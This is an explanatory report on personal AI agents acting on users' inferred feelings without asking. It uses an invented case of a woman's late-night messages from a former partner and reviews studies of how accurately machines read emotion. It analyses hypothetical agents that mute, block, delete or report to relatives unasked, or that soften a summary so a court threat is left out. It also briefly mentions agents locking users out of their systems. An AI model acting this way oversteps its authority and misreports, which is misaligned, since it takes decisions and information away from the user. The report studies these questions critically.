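# AI Agents That Act on a User's Inferred Emotional State Without Asking

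## What it means to act on an inferred feeling

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that can act in a person's accounts and on their devices as well as produce text. A personal agent works with one person's messages, mail, calendar, photos, and sometimes location. Much of this material relates to how that person feels. An agent that can read and hide messages could guess that a hostile one will hurt the user and hide it without asking. Whether an agent should ever do this is a question for AI ethics and human-computer interaction, and it draws on the psychology of emotion and the law of consent.

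### Agents and what they can see

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in having tools and memory. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, defines an autonomous agent as a system that keeps a persistent state between interactions, plans in several steps toward goals the user has set, calls outside tools and services to carry out the plan, and can act without a human approving each step. By this definition, a chatbot has neither the tools nor the persistent state. Many products sold as chatbots now have both, so the same app may be a chatbot in one conversation and an agent in the next.

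Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that a language model alone can draft a letter, while an agent with an email tool can send it. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the trend is mainly in coding. The same categories apply in private life, where an agent that can only read messages may misjudge a feeling but cannot act on the mistake.

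Assistants that can both read and act reached ordinary phones and inboxes in 2026. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, which searches a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and takes actions across apps. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by September it was available in iOS 27 as a beta with a waitlist and did most of its processing on the phone. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, draws on connected apps, past chats, location and websites where the user is signed in. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that it can reply to, forward and label email, and cancel calendar events. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications and modifying the user's data. Google's list of what Spark can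 do in Gmail does not include blocking a sender, though Spark can also operate a browser in which the user is signed in. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that a related feature, Tasks in Gemini, became free in six countries in November.

### Stated and inferred feelings

A stated feeling is one the user has put into words, such as "I'm frightened of him", which psychologists call a self-report. An inferred feeling is a conclusion a model draws from evidence such as word choice, tone of voice, the hour or a cancelled dinner. European regulators drew a similar line for the EU's AI Act. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports their example, in which identifying a smile is not emotion recognition but concluding that the person is happy is. The Act uses the term more narrowly than most people do. The EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition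 system* covers only inferences from biometric data, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines put inference from written text outside the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An agent that reads someone's messages and concludes that she is miserable is still inferring an emotion in the ordinary sense.

An agent can infer things that a text doesn't state. For one experiment, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gave each of its invented personas an inbox of ten emails. The bodies of the emails did not necessarily name the persona's attributes, but they included details from which an agent could infer them. An agent can infer feelings in the same way, and some researchers already assume that agents will. A prompt in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a personal agent as having detailed insight into a user's "recurring struggles, motivations,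 and emotional dynamics".

Stated and inferred material can also get mixed up in an agent's memory. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents. GAIA, an assistant, treats only the user's own statements as evidence about them and excludes its own earlier claims. Miru, a companion app, stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue. These impressions may be wrong, the user never confirmed them, and the conversation doesn't show whether a familiar-sounding reply is based on the user's words or the model's guess. Reviewing earlier work on systems that anticipate needs, *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) observes that people understand a system's action more easily when it is based on a preference they stated than when it is based on patterns in their data, which they may not know exist.

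### An invented example

In this invented example, Ruth's agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and reminds her of any she has missed. At 11:40 p.m., after her former partner Colin has sent five messages in an hour, she types to the agent, "I can't take another message from him." Then she puts the phone down.

Ruth has stated a limit. She has not named a feeling, said how long the limit lasts or asked for anything. To act on her sentence, the agent has to infer that she is overwhelmed, that the cause is Colin's messages rather than a long day, and that she wants them to stop, when she may only want to complain about them. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) separate the scene, which an observer can identify, from the context, which is what the situation means to the person in it. The same living room can be "my home" or someone else's. They have not tested their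 conceptual model, but it fits Ruth's case, because the hour and the five messages are scene and what she meant is context.

A wrong guess is more serious in two variants. In the co-parent variant, Colin and Ruth have a child together, and some of his messages are about pick-up times or a fever. In the threat variant, Colin has threatened Ruth, so his next message might terrify her, but it might also be dangerous for her to miss it.

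### From a softer tone to a message to her sister

The table lists responses the agent could make, roughly in order of intrusiveness. The last column applies when Ruth has neither asked for the response nor set up a rule that covers it.

| Response | In Ruth's case | Unilateral action? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tone | The agent answers briefly and gently | No. Only the agent's own manner changes |
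| Making a suggestion | It shows a button that mutes Colin until morning | No. Nothing happens unless she taps it |
| Asking | It asks whether to hold his messages until eight, and waits | No. She decides |
| Muting for a night | Colin's messages arrive silently until eight | Yes, though she can easily undo it if she knows about it |
| Blocking a contact | Colin can no longer reach her on that service | Yes. Unblocking him may not recover what he sent in the meantime |
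| Deleting messages | The five messages disappear | Yes, and perhaps for good |
| Notifying another person | The agent tells her sister that Ruth is in distress | Yes. The sister cannot unlearn it |

The order can change. In the threat variant, Ruth might mind losing a message far more than getting a worried call from her sister, because she could have shown the message to the police.

The milder responses are already ordinary product features. Apple's Messages and Mail offer one-tap suggestions based on a conversation, such as adding an event to the calendar. At the other end of the range, ChatGPT already has a feature, Trusted Contact, that resembles notifying another person. Even a remark can be intrusive. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes situations in which nobody has asked the agent for anything and the agent passes the test by staying silent about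 sensitive personal context.

Researchers often call all of these behaviours "proactive". Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that the word covers both simple reminders and systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. "Unilateral action" is a narrower term for an action that changes something in the user's world without the user having requested or approved it, either specifically or through a standing rule. The term fits awkwardly with the usual idea of a user, whom *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. When an agent blocks Colin on Ruth's account unasked, Ruth owns the account but has issued no request that covers the block.

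The clause about standing rules matters because an agent can follow a user's rule and still act on an inferred feeling. Spark's users can set schedules that an event triggers. Google gives the example of a delayed flight, where the agent notifies the traveller and proposes a new itinerary. Ruth could in principle write a similar rule, such as "when I'm upset late at night, hold Colin's messages until eight." An agent that followed it would not be acting unilaterally, but it would have to judge whether Ruth was upset, whereas a flight delay is a matter of record.

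A spam filter changes what a user sees without asking about each message it hides. But most people know that their mail has a filter, can open the spam folder and choose to leave the filter on, which comes close to approving a standing rule. If a provider switches on a filter that the user has never heard of, the filtering is unilateral, though usually harmless. In both cases, the filter sorts by features of the message and its sender. A filter that hid Colin's messages from Ruth because she seemed fragile tonight would be acting on an inferred feeling, even if it used the same folder.

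The softened summary is a harder case. Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of her unread mail, which includes an angry email from Colin that calls her a liar and says he will go to court over the weekends. The agent infers that she is near her limit and reports that Colin would like to talk about the weekend schedule. Ruth will now decide what to do tomorrow without knowing about the court threat, and she has no reason to open the email and find out. On a strict reading, nothing in her world has changed, because she requested the summary and the email is still untouched in her inbox. It makes more sense to count what she relies on the agent to tell her as part of her world. The summary is then a unilateral action if it leaves out, without saying so, something she would want to know before deciding what to do. If the agent had written that the email was hostile, that Colin threatened court and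 that the summary left out the insults, the agent would only have changed its tone.

A search of news, the web and research papers found no documented case of a deployed agent blocking a contact solely because of an inferred feeling. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the search was brief and a quiet block would be hard to notice. Agents have acted against their users in other ways, such as by locking them out of their own systems, a pattern that *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) criticises.

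The closest examples come from companion apps. While it runs, Miru keeps an estimate of the user's mood that changes the longer she is away. Its developers wrote a prompt that invites the model to interpret quietness as holding back and a long absence as a sign that her feelings have cooled. After a long enough silence, the app may send a light greeting. Feng and colleagues learned this from the code and did not run the app. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. At its next scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked, and she was "really moved". The agent had acted on what it took to matter to her, but it only searched the web. Neither case involved a third person or hid anything from the user.

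### The argument for acting

The case for letting Ruth's agent act at once can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent can tell what Ruth feels.
2. The feeling shows which action would serve her.
3. Acting at once does more good than asking.
4. Ruth has given permission, or none is needed.

Therefore the agent may act.

The premises all deserve to be taken seriously. People tell AI systems a great deal about their inner lives. Pillay's *'We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands'* reports that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to a bot at least once a month for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal matters, and AI companies are working to make their models better at detecting emotion in a voice. Ruth's agent has more to go on than most of her friends would: her sentence, the time, Colin's five messages and perhaps a record of how earlier evenings like this one went.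 A friend with half that information would not doubt that she was having a bad night.

Feelings also tend to suggest what to do about them. Fear is a reason to get away from its cause, and someone overwhelmed by messages seems to need fewer of them. An agent with a long memory might also find a pattern that Ruth hasn't noticed, such as sleeping badly and canceling plans after every late exchange with Colin. People who are close to each other often act on this kind of knowledge, and Ruth usually thanks a friend who takes the phone out of her hand and tells her to wait until tomorrow.

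Asking is itself an interruption. If the agent asks "Shall I block Colin?", it puts his name back on her screen just after she has said she can't take any more of him, and it makes her decide when she is least fit to. She may not see the question before his sixth message arrives. Muting him does her little harm if the agent has guessed wrong, as long as it tells her in the morning.

The fourth premise can be defended in two ways. The first is that Ruth gave permission when she turned the agent on, connected it to her messages and gave it the job of managing them, since people who delegate a job do not normally expect to approve every step. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes the same arrangement, in which the user chooses which apps to connect and the agent is meant to check first only before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. On this view, a one-night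 mute is part of the job she delegated. The second is that the agent does not need permission, because the action is small and reversible or, in the threat variant, because there is an emergency and waiting for her consent could get her hurt.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so it is less secure than any one of them. If each premise held 90% of the time when the earlier ones did, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The premises also get harder to meet as the action gets more drastic. Knowing that Ruth is upset tonight may be enough to justify silence until eight in the morning. To block Colin for good, the agent would need to know how she will feel next month and, in the co-parent variant, how the message about the fever will reach her.

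## How accurately machines infer what people feel

Premise 1 is that Ruth's agent can tell what she feels. Researchers test claims like this by comparing the guess with a standard, usually either a self-report or an observer label. A self-report is the person's own account, such as a rating from 1 to 9 of how pleasant she feels. An observer label is the judgement of someone else who has read her words, heard her voice or seen her face. Self-reports are imperfect because people forget, round off and sometimes have no word for what they feel. But if the agent mutes Colin for Ruth's sake, what matters is how the evening feels to her, and an observer's impression is only indirect evidence of that.

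Many of the studies place feelings on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Activation, also called arousal, runs from calm to agitated or excited. Panic and gloom are both unpleasant, but activation is high in panic and low in gloom. Ruth could have typed "I can't take another message from him" in either state.

### What a model learns from observers

To train an emotion recogniser, researchers collect recordings or texts and have people label the emotion in each one. The model guesses the label for each example, and a training program adjusts the model slightly to bring its guesses closer to the labels. After many rounds, the researchers test the model on new examples labelled by the same kind of observer.

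Suppose a speaker jokes her way through a miserable week and listeners label the clip cheerful. "Cheerful" is then the correct answer in training and in the test, and a model that detected the misery would lose points. A high score means that the model can predict what listeners will think, but the test can't show when they are wrong about the speaker. The same is true when general-purpose language models, which can name emotions without this training, are scored against observer labels.

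### Speakers' own ratings

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models that learned from observers predict what speakers report about themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). It is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly, 0 when there is no agreement, and negative when one set tends to fall as the other rises:

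CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of the estimates + variance of the self-reports + squared difference between their means)

The covariance measures how far the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The last term penalizes estimates that are consistently too high or too low, an error that doesn't affect the ordinary correlation coefficient, r. If Ruth rates five evenings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for pleasantness and her agent estimates 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, r is a perfect 1 because the order and spacing are right, but the CCC is only 0.5 because every estimate is two points too high.

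The team used three collections of English speech. MSP-Podcast has 237 hours of podcast conversation from 2,172 speakers, labeled by listeners. MuSE has 273 natural monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated their own valence and activation right after each one. IEMOCAP has acted conversations, and the actors rated 2,411 short segments after watching recordings of themselves. As far as the researchers know, MuSE and IEMOCAP are the only audio collections with self-reports of valence and activation, which helps explain why developers rely so much on observers' labels.

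In MuSE, human observers' averaged labels agreed poorly with the speakers' own ratings, with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would still be no use for inferring how activated the speakers felt. Agreement was much better in IEMOCAP, at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. The researchers think this is probably because the actors rated themselves afterwards from the recording, where they could see much of what the observers saw.

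They then compared three setups. The first trained models only on the podcast listeners' labels, and the second trained the same models further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports. The third used two openly available language models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, with no extra training. Some of the trained models worked from audio and others from transcripts. The table gives the CCC for WavLM, an audio model, when trained only on the podcast labels.

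| Recordings | Standard | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Listeners' labels | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MuSE monologues | Observers' labels | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| MuSE monologues | Speakers' self-reports | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP acted conversations | Observers' labels | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| IEMOCAP acted conversations | Actors' self-reports | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the natural monologues, the same model, given the same recordings, had a fair score for predicting observers' ratings of activation but a score near zero for predicting the speakers' own ratings. The other models did little better, and none exceeded 0.13 for self-reported activation when given whole monologues. For self-reported valence, most scored between 0.26 and 0.34, but WavLM dropped to 0.04 after the further training on actors, perhaps because acted speech is a poor guide to natural speech.

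The most encouraging result for premise 1 came from sorting the recordings by how much the content mattered to the speaker. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate this from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and personal or external. At level 5, the same language model's CCC with self-reported valence was 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP, compared with 0.49 and 0.65 at level 4. At the two lowest levels, the models' scores were near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. Strong, personal statements seem much easier to read than passing moods. Ruth's sentence about Colin would probably rate high, unlike a curt reply to a colleague about a meeting room.

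The 0.8 warrants caution. A language model assigned the significance ratings, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of them by hand. MuSE has only 273 monologues, and the top level contains only some of them. The CCC also tends to rise when the true values are widely spread. People's most significant stories may be either very happy or very sad, and it is easier to tell those apart than to rank mild moods. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE, but this would also happen if significant stories fell at both ends of the scale. They did not repeat the analysis for activation, which they considered too unreliable. An agent might therefore learn from Ruth's sentence that her evening is going badly without learning how agitated she is.

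### Authors and readers of the same posts

Readers' judgments of the emotions in a text also differ from the writer's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers labelled their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

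The researchers treated the authors' labels as correct and scored everyone else with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reader's chosen emotions that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's chosen emotions that the reader also chose. F1 is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 1. The average F1 across emotions was 0.28 for the dissimilar strangers, 0.32 for the similar ones and 0.40 for the language models.

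The models did better mostly because they found more of the authors' emotions, half against 29% for readers who resembled the author. Only 38% of the emotions the models named were right, the same as for those readers. That precision is the more worrying figure for an agent that will act on the emotions it names. On grief, sadness and curiosity, the similar readers did as well as the models or better.

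These models are now old, and the labels people gave their own posts are an imperfect record of what they felt. People labelled posts up to a year old, and the instructions asked which emotions the post expressed, which can differ from what its author felt while writing it. Still, an author knows what she meant to express better than anyone else, and readers missed much of it. The language models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did. If a second model gave the same answer as Ruth's agent, that would be weak confirmation, since the two could easily share a mistake.

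The study supports a modest version of premise 1, that a language model can infer feelings from a stranger's post at least as well as another stranger can. It did not test readers who know the writer, such as friends. Ruth's sister, for example, can compare "fine, whatever" with thirty years of Ruth's other messages.

### Why test scores look so much better

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six language models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, on five standard emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new test questions, which the researchers then tried out on human participants.

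The result is real, but the test measures knowledge about emotions in general. A question of this type might describe Dana, whose colleague has just presented her idea as his own, and ask whether she most likely feels angry, guilty, relieved or proud. The question's author has already picked out the relevant facts and narrowed the possible feelings to four. A real person in Dana's position might be glad to be rid of the project, but Dana is fictional, so the answer can only be checked against a scoring key.

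Ruth's agent has none of this help. It has to work out which of her hundreds of messages are relevant tonight, it has no list of possible feelings to choose from, and Ruth may not feel what people usually feel. Knowing that most people would be upset by five messages from a former partner is useful for a first guess, but it isn't enough to tell whether Ruth is upset or is so used to Colin by now that she just finds him tedious.

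Among people, too, skill at recognizing acted emotions carries over poorly to judging what real speakers feel. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy*, gave 101 professionals, a third of them trained in therapy, a standard test in which they matched short clips of acted emotions to one of twelve labels. The professionals also watched or listened to real people talking about a bad experience and wrote down what they thought each speaker was feeling at certain moments. The speakers had already noted their own unspoken feelings at those moments. Scores on the standard test only weakly predicted success with the real speakers, and only when the professionals judged feelings from sound alone. An earlier meta-analysis had found that the two skills shared about 7% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.26.

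Flykt and colleagues suggest that one reason is the short list of labels, which makes a test easier. If only one label is positive, a test-taker can find the answer just by noticing that the expression is pleasant. Another reason they suggest is that real speakers manage their expressions. Everyone in these clips was describing something bad, and all of them smiled at some point. The tests had people judge voices and faces, so they are only an analogy for language models, but they give a reason to want evidence from real users.

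### Newer models and real users

Two groups of researchers published such evidence in 2026. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults a companion app called PAIR for two weeks. Several times a day, the participants typed or spoke a description of something that had happened and rated how they felt on nine-point scales. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the description. The app hid its estimates until the participants had rated themselves, so that they couldn't just agree with it. The study produced 1,093 sessions.

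The language model's estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.67 for valence, 0.54 for dominance, meaning how much in control people felt, and 0.24 for activation. They were off by an average of 1.2 points for valence and 1.65 for activation. In a simpler task, the estimate only had to fall in the correct half of the scale. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54 for valence and only 0.15 for activation. The language model did much better on valence than a method that scores words from a dictionary of emotional associations, which reached a correlation of 0.32. These are ordinary correlations, which don't penalise a constant error, so they can't be compared directly with El-Tawil's figures. In both sets of results, though, valence was fairly readable and activation hardly at all.

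In interviews, eight of the 19 participants described cases where the app identified the right general feeling but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Ruth's agent is most likely to make this mistake, because being overwhelmed by Colin and merely complaining about him are both unpleasant. The evidence supports the claim that the agent can tell Ruth is having a bad evening. The case for acting at once depends on the agent also being able to tell that she is at her limit, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

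Some of PAIR's difficulty may come from discarding tone of voice. Participants spoke in about a fifth of the sessions, but PAIR converted their speech to text before making its estimate. An agent that kept the audio would have more information, but it might not do much better, since El-Tawil's team found that their audio model also failed on self-reported activation in natural speech.

PAIR had advantages that Ruth's agent would often lack. Its users deliberately described their feelings to a system they knew would interpret them. Some adapted their wording to it. One softened her language because the app kept exaggerating her reactions, and another began to state how strongly she felt. Ruth's agent would mostly read messages she wrote to other people, in which she may be hiding how she feels. PAIR also had a profile of each user, an example of how that person rated a past event, and notes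 on its earlier mistakes. Even so, its errors on valence did not shrink reliably over the two weeks.

Users also could not have spotted the errors from how well the app seemed to understand them. They rated its understanding at 5 or more out of 7 in 96% of sessions, but these ratings had almost no relation to how close its estimates were. In interviews, users said they felt understood when the app asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. A company that judged its agent by whether users felt understood could therefore have a popular product without knowing how often it was wrong.

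The other 2026 test had less favorable results. For the benchmark *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recruited eleven adults in the United States, who held 200 conversations with chatbots about assigned topics such as money, family and dating. Participants could mark any turn where their mood shifted or was strong, choosing from twenty emotion words. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted these marks turn by turn from the transcripts. Ten of them had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141, and the eleventh scored 0.106.

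This test is severe because it requires exact matches. The twenty labels include "jittery" and "nervous", which are easy to confuse, and leave out "sad", "happy" and "calm". When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, the scores rose to between 0.23 and 0.28, which is still low. Small and large models from several companies got almost the same result on exact labels. If ability were the main obstacle, the most capable models should have scored higher. It seems more likely that the transcripts often don't contain the answer, or that the labels are too fine for anyone to match. Later models may do better, but even a more capable model can't infer a feeling from a transcript that contains no sign of it.

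Giving the models each participant's psychological profile and pre-conversation mood did not improve most models' overall scores either. This is some evidence that knowing a lot about Ruth will not be enough for an agent to read her well, though questionnaire scores are a poor substitute for years of messages.

Two of the harder conditions apply to Ruth. Models scored lowest on romantic relationships, which include breakups, both in emotion prediction and across the whole benchmark, although topic made only a modest difference. They also did worse when the participant's mood deteriorated during the conversation, averaging 0.195 with partial credit, compared with 0.287 when mood improved. An agent that steps in when someone is getting more upset would be relying on its guesses in the situation where models were least accurate on this benchmark.

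### Heart rate and stress

A smartwatch might avoid the ambiguity of words, since people don't choose their heart rate. The largest test of this idea in this report comes from a Dutch project to build an early warning system for depression. For *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students a Garmin smartwatch to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, the students used their phones to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and movement. The analysis covered up to 781 students, 730 of them for stress.

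The researchers compared each student with herself at other times, as an agent watching one person would. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. A one-point rise on the seven-point survey scale went with a rise of about half a point out of 100 on the watch. Time of day mattered far more, with scores around 20 points higher from midday onwards than in the morning. For a substantial number of students, the watch's score fell when their reported stress rose. The researchers matched the watch data to the surveys in fifteen ways, varying the length and timing of the window, and the link was weak in all of them.

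The watch data matched students' reports of tiredness and sleep better than their reports of stress. The watch's "body battery", a score for remaining energy, fell slightly when students said they were tired, with a standardised link of −0.082. The strongest link, 0.26, was between reported sleep quality and the sleep duration the watch recorded. A night that a student rated one point better was about 20 minutes longer. An agent with Ruth's watch data would have better grounds for concluding that she slept badly than that she is stressed.

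Heart rate responds to arousal of any kind. Fried, one of the researchers, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* that a fast pulse can come from fear, excitement, stress or sexual arousal. Siepe and colleagues add that "stress" may have a different meaning in physiology than it does for the person answering the question. They mention a study in which the same watch model recorded raised heart rates and stress scores after vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. The self-reports were also limited, because a single question measures stress poorly and the students reported little of it, averaging 2.4 out of 7, which left less variation for the watch to track. Low stress would also make alerts less reliable, because most alerts for a rare state are false unless the detector is very accurate.

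Heart rate did somewhat better in a laboratory study. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025), 60 people rested and then did mentally stressful tasks while wearing the same Garmin model and a chest strap that recorded heart activity. The watch's stress score differed between rest and stress. Of the physiological measures, plain heart rate had the strongest association with the stress people reported, while the Garmin score only marginally improved predictions of it.

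The two studies are compatible. In a laboratory, researchers remove most other reasons for a pulse to rise, so a change probably comes from the task. At home, Ruth's heart might speed up because of Colin's fifth message, the stairs, a film or someone she likes. Her agent could rule out some of these, because it may have her location and calendar and can see when the message arrived. This context might make heart rate more informative than it was for the students, whose watches had no such information. That is reasonable to hope, but neither study tested heart rate combined with context.

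### Faces

Researchers have long disputed whether faces reliably show what people feel. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes the traditional view that emotions such as anger, fear, happiness and sadness each have a typical facial expression. If that were right, software could identify a feeling by identifying the expression. In an influential 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues argued against this view. They argued that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but are also often angry without scowling. A scowl can also mean concentration or discomfort, and expressions vary with culture and situation. On their account, detecting a scowl does not give software a good basis for reporting anger.

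Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues (2021) found in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* that even professional actors portrayed emotional states with varied facial expressions. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) object that studies have traditionally used posed faces, and that researchers confuse how people respond to an expression with how accurately they read the feeling behind it. Software trained on posed faces would have the same problem.

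*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) is the best reply to the sceptics. Participants in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotionally evocative videos and reported what they felt. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling about it very well, and facial movements had largely the same meanings across the cultures. So faces do carry information about feelings. But individuals varied a great deal, and averaging over many viewers removes that variation, whereas an agent inferring one user's feelings has only one face to work from.

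Some feelings that follow a breakup may also not be recognisable from a person's face. Jealousy and regret appear to have no distinctive expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026), so an observer may have to recognise them from context.

People's faces may be even less informative when they talk to a machine. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk with a small humanoid robot and then report what they had felt. Software that read their faces matched the self-reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It detected disgust or anger in 25 of 40 conversations, although people mostly said they were happy, calm or attentive. The researchers call this a "poker face" effect. People looked stern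 while concentrating on the robot, and the software classified the sternness as hostility. Software reading Ruth's face through a phone camera could make the same error when she frowns at a spreadsheet.

A language model that analysed what the participants said did better, at 45%. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases but missed calmness in seven of nine. It also sometimes labelled a past feeling in a story as a present one. Someone who says she was scared but later found it funny is not scared now. An agent that reads old messages and photos needs some way to make this distinction, so that if Ruth tells a friend how frightened she was of Colin last winter, it doesn't conclude that she is frightened tonight. The study was small, and it used GPT-4, so newer models may make the mistake less often.

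### People whom the models read less well

Average accuracy also hides differences between people. The largest gap in these studies was between AttuneBench participants with and without a reported mental health diagnosis. Six reported none, and five reported at least one, such as anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD. With partial credit for near misses, the models' average emotion score was 0.310 for the people without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. All eleven models showed the gap, but they all read the same conversations, so two or three participants who were hard to read could account for it. Lubrano and colleagues suspect that their list of emotion words is less suited to how some people express feelings. If so, an agent that sorted feelings into similar categories would have the same difficulty.

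In the three-region study of facial expression, many expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe, which suggests a cultural difference. Software with thresholds set on American faces could therefore miss or underestimate a Japanese user's strong feelings. Readers of social media posts were slightly more accurate, by a statistically reliable margin, when they shared the author's age group, gender and racial group. When Li and colleagues told language models who the author was, the models improved only marginally.

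None of these studies compares speakers of different dialects. AttuneBench accepted only native English speakers living in the United States, so its scores don't measure how well the models would read second-language speakers or people who write in a regional or minority variety of English. An insult between close friends in one community can look hostile to an outsider, and an agent that hides hostile messages could make the same mistake and hide friendly ones.

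Some studies excluded vulnerable people to protect them, so the accuracy figures come mostly from people who were fairly well. The smartwatch project excluded students with moderate to severe depression or suicidal thoughts. PAIR excluded anyone in psychological or psychiatric treatment, and all its participants were under 34. A company that wanted its agent to intervene when users were in serious distress would be relying on figures from a different group. AttuneBench's results for its five participants with a diagnosis are weak evidence that accuracy would be lower for those users.

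## From a feeling to a decision to act, ask or wait

Premise 2 is that Ruth's feeling shows which action would serve her. This may be false even if the agent is right that she is miserable tonight because of Colin's messages. People with the same feeling can want different things, and what someone wants at the height of a feeling may not be what she wants the next day.

### One feeling, several wishes

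Imagine that Ruth, in the co-parent variant, is angry with Colin on two evenings. On Monday he has called her a liar, and she wants to hear nothing from him for a week. On Thursday he has cancelled his weekend with their child, and she wants to confront him that night. Software that labelled her "angry" would be right both times, but blocking him would suit her only on Monday. On Thursday it would prevent the conversation she wants. Jung and colleagues recommend that an agent vary how strongly it intervenes, rather than simply intervening or not.

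Emotions push people toward typical responses. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews research on how people judge emotional situations other than their own. It reports that anger makes people surer of their conclusions and readier to act, usually against whoever angered them, while sorrow makes them more passive and fear readies them to escape.

This supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Anger, sorrow and fear are all unpleasant, and language models are much better at estimating how unpleasant a feeling is than at naming it exactly. An inclination also differs from a wish, since someone angry enough to write a furious reply may hope that a friend will talk her out of sending it.

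### What Ruth will want in the morning

Psychologists call emotional states "hot" and calm ones "cold", and they call people's mistakes in predicting one from the other "empathy gaps". In a cold–hot gap, a calm person underestimates how much a strong feeling will change her. For example, people who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist food later. In a hot–cold gap, a person with a strong feeling expects to keep wanting what she wants now. A hungry person may think chocolate cake would tempt her even after a big dinner. Ruth could sincerely want Colin out of her life at 11:40 p.m. and by Saturday want to settle the weekends with him.

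Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment at a campus gym in which researchers asked people to imagine being lost on a hike without food or water. They randomly assigned each person to answer either before or after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Of those who answered before exercise, 61% said that thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92% of those who answered afterwards. Their own warmth and thirst had affected how they imagined a quite different situation. But thirst is very different from feelings about a former partner, and these people were not predicting what they would want once they had cooled down. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated hot–cold gaps less often than cold–hot ones, so there is less evidence for the direction that matters to Ruth tonight.

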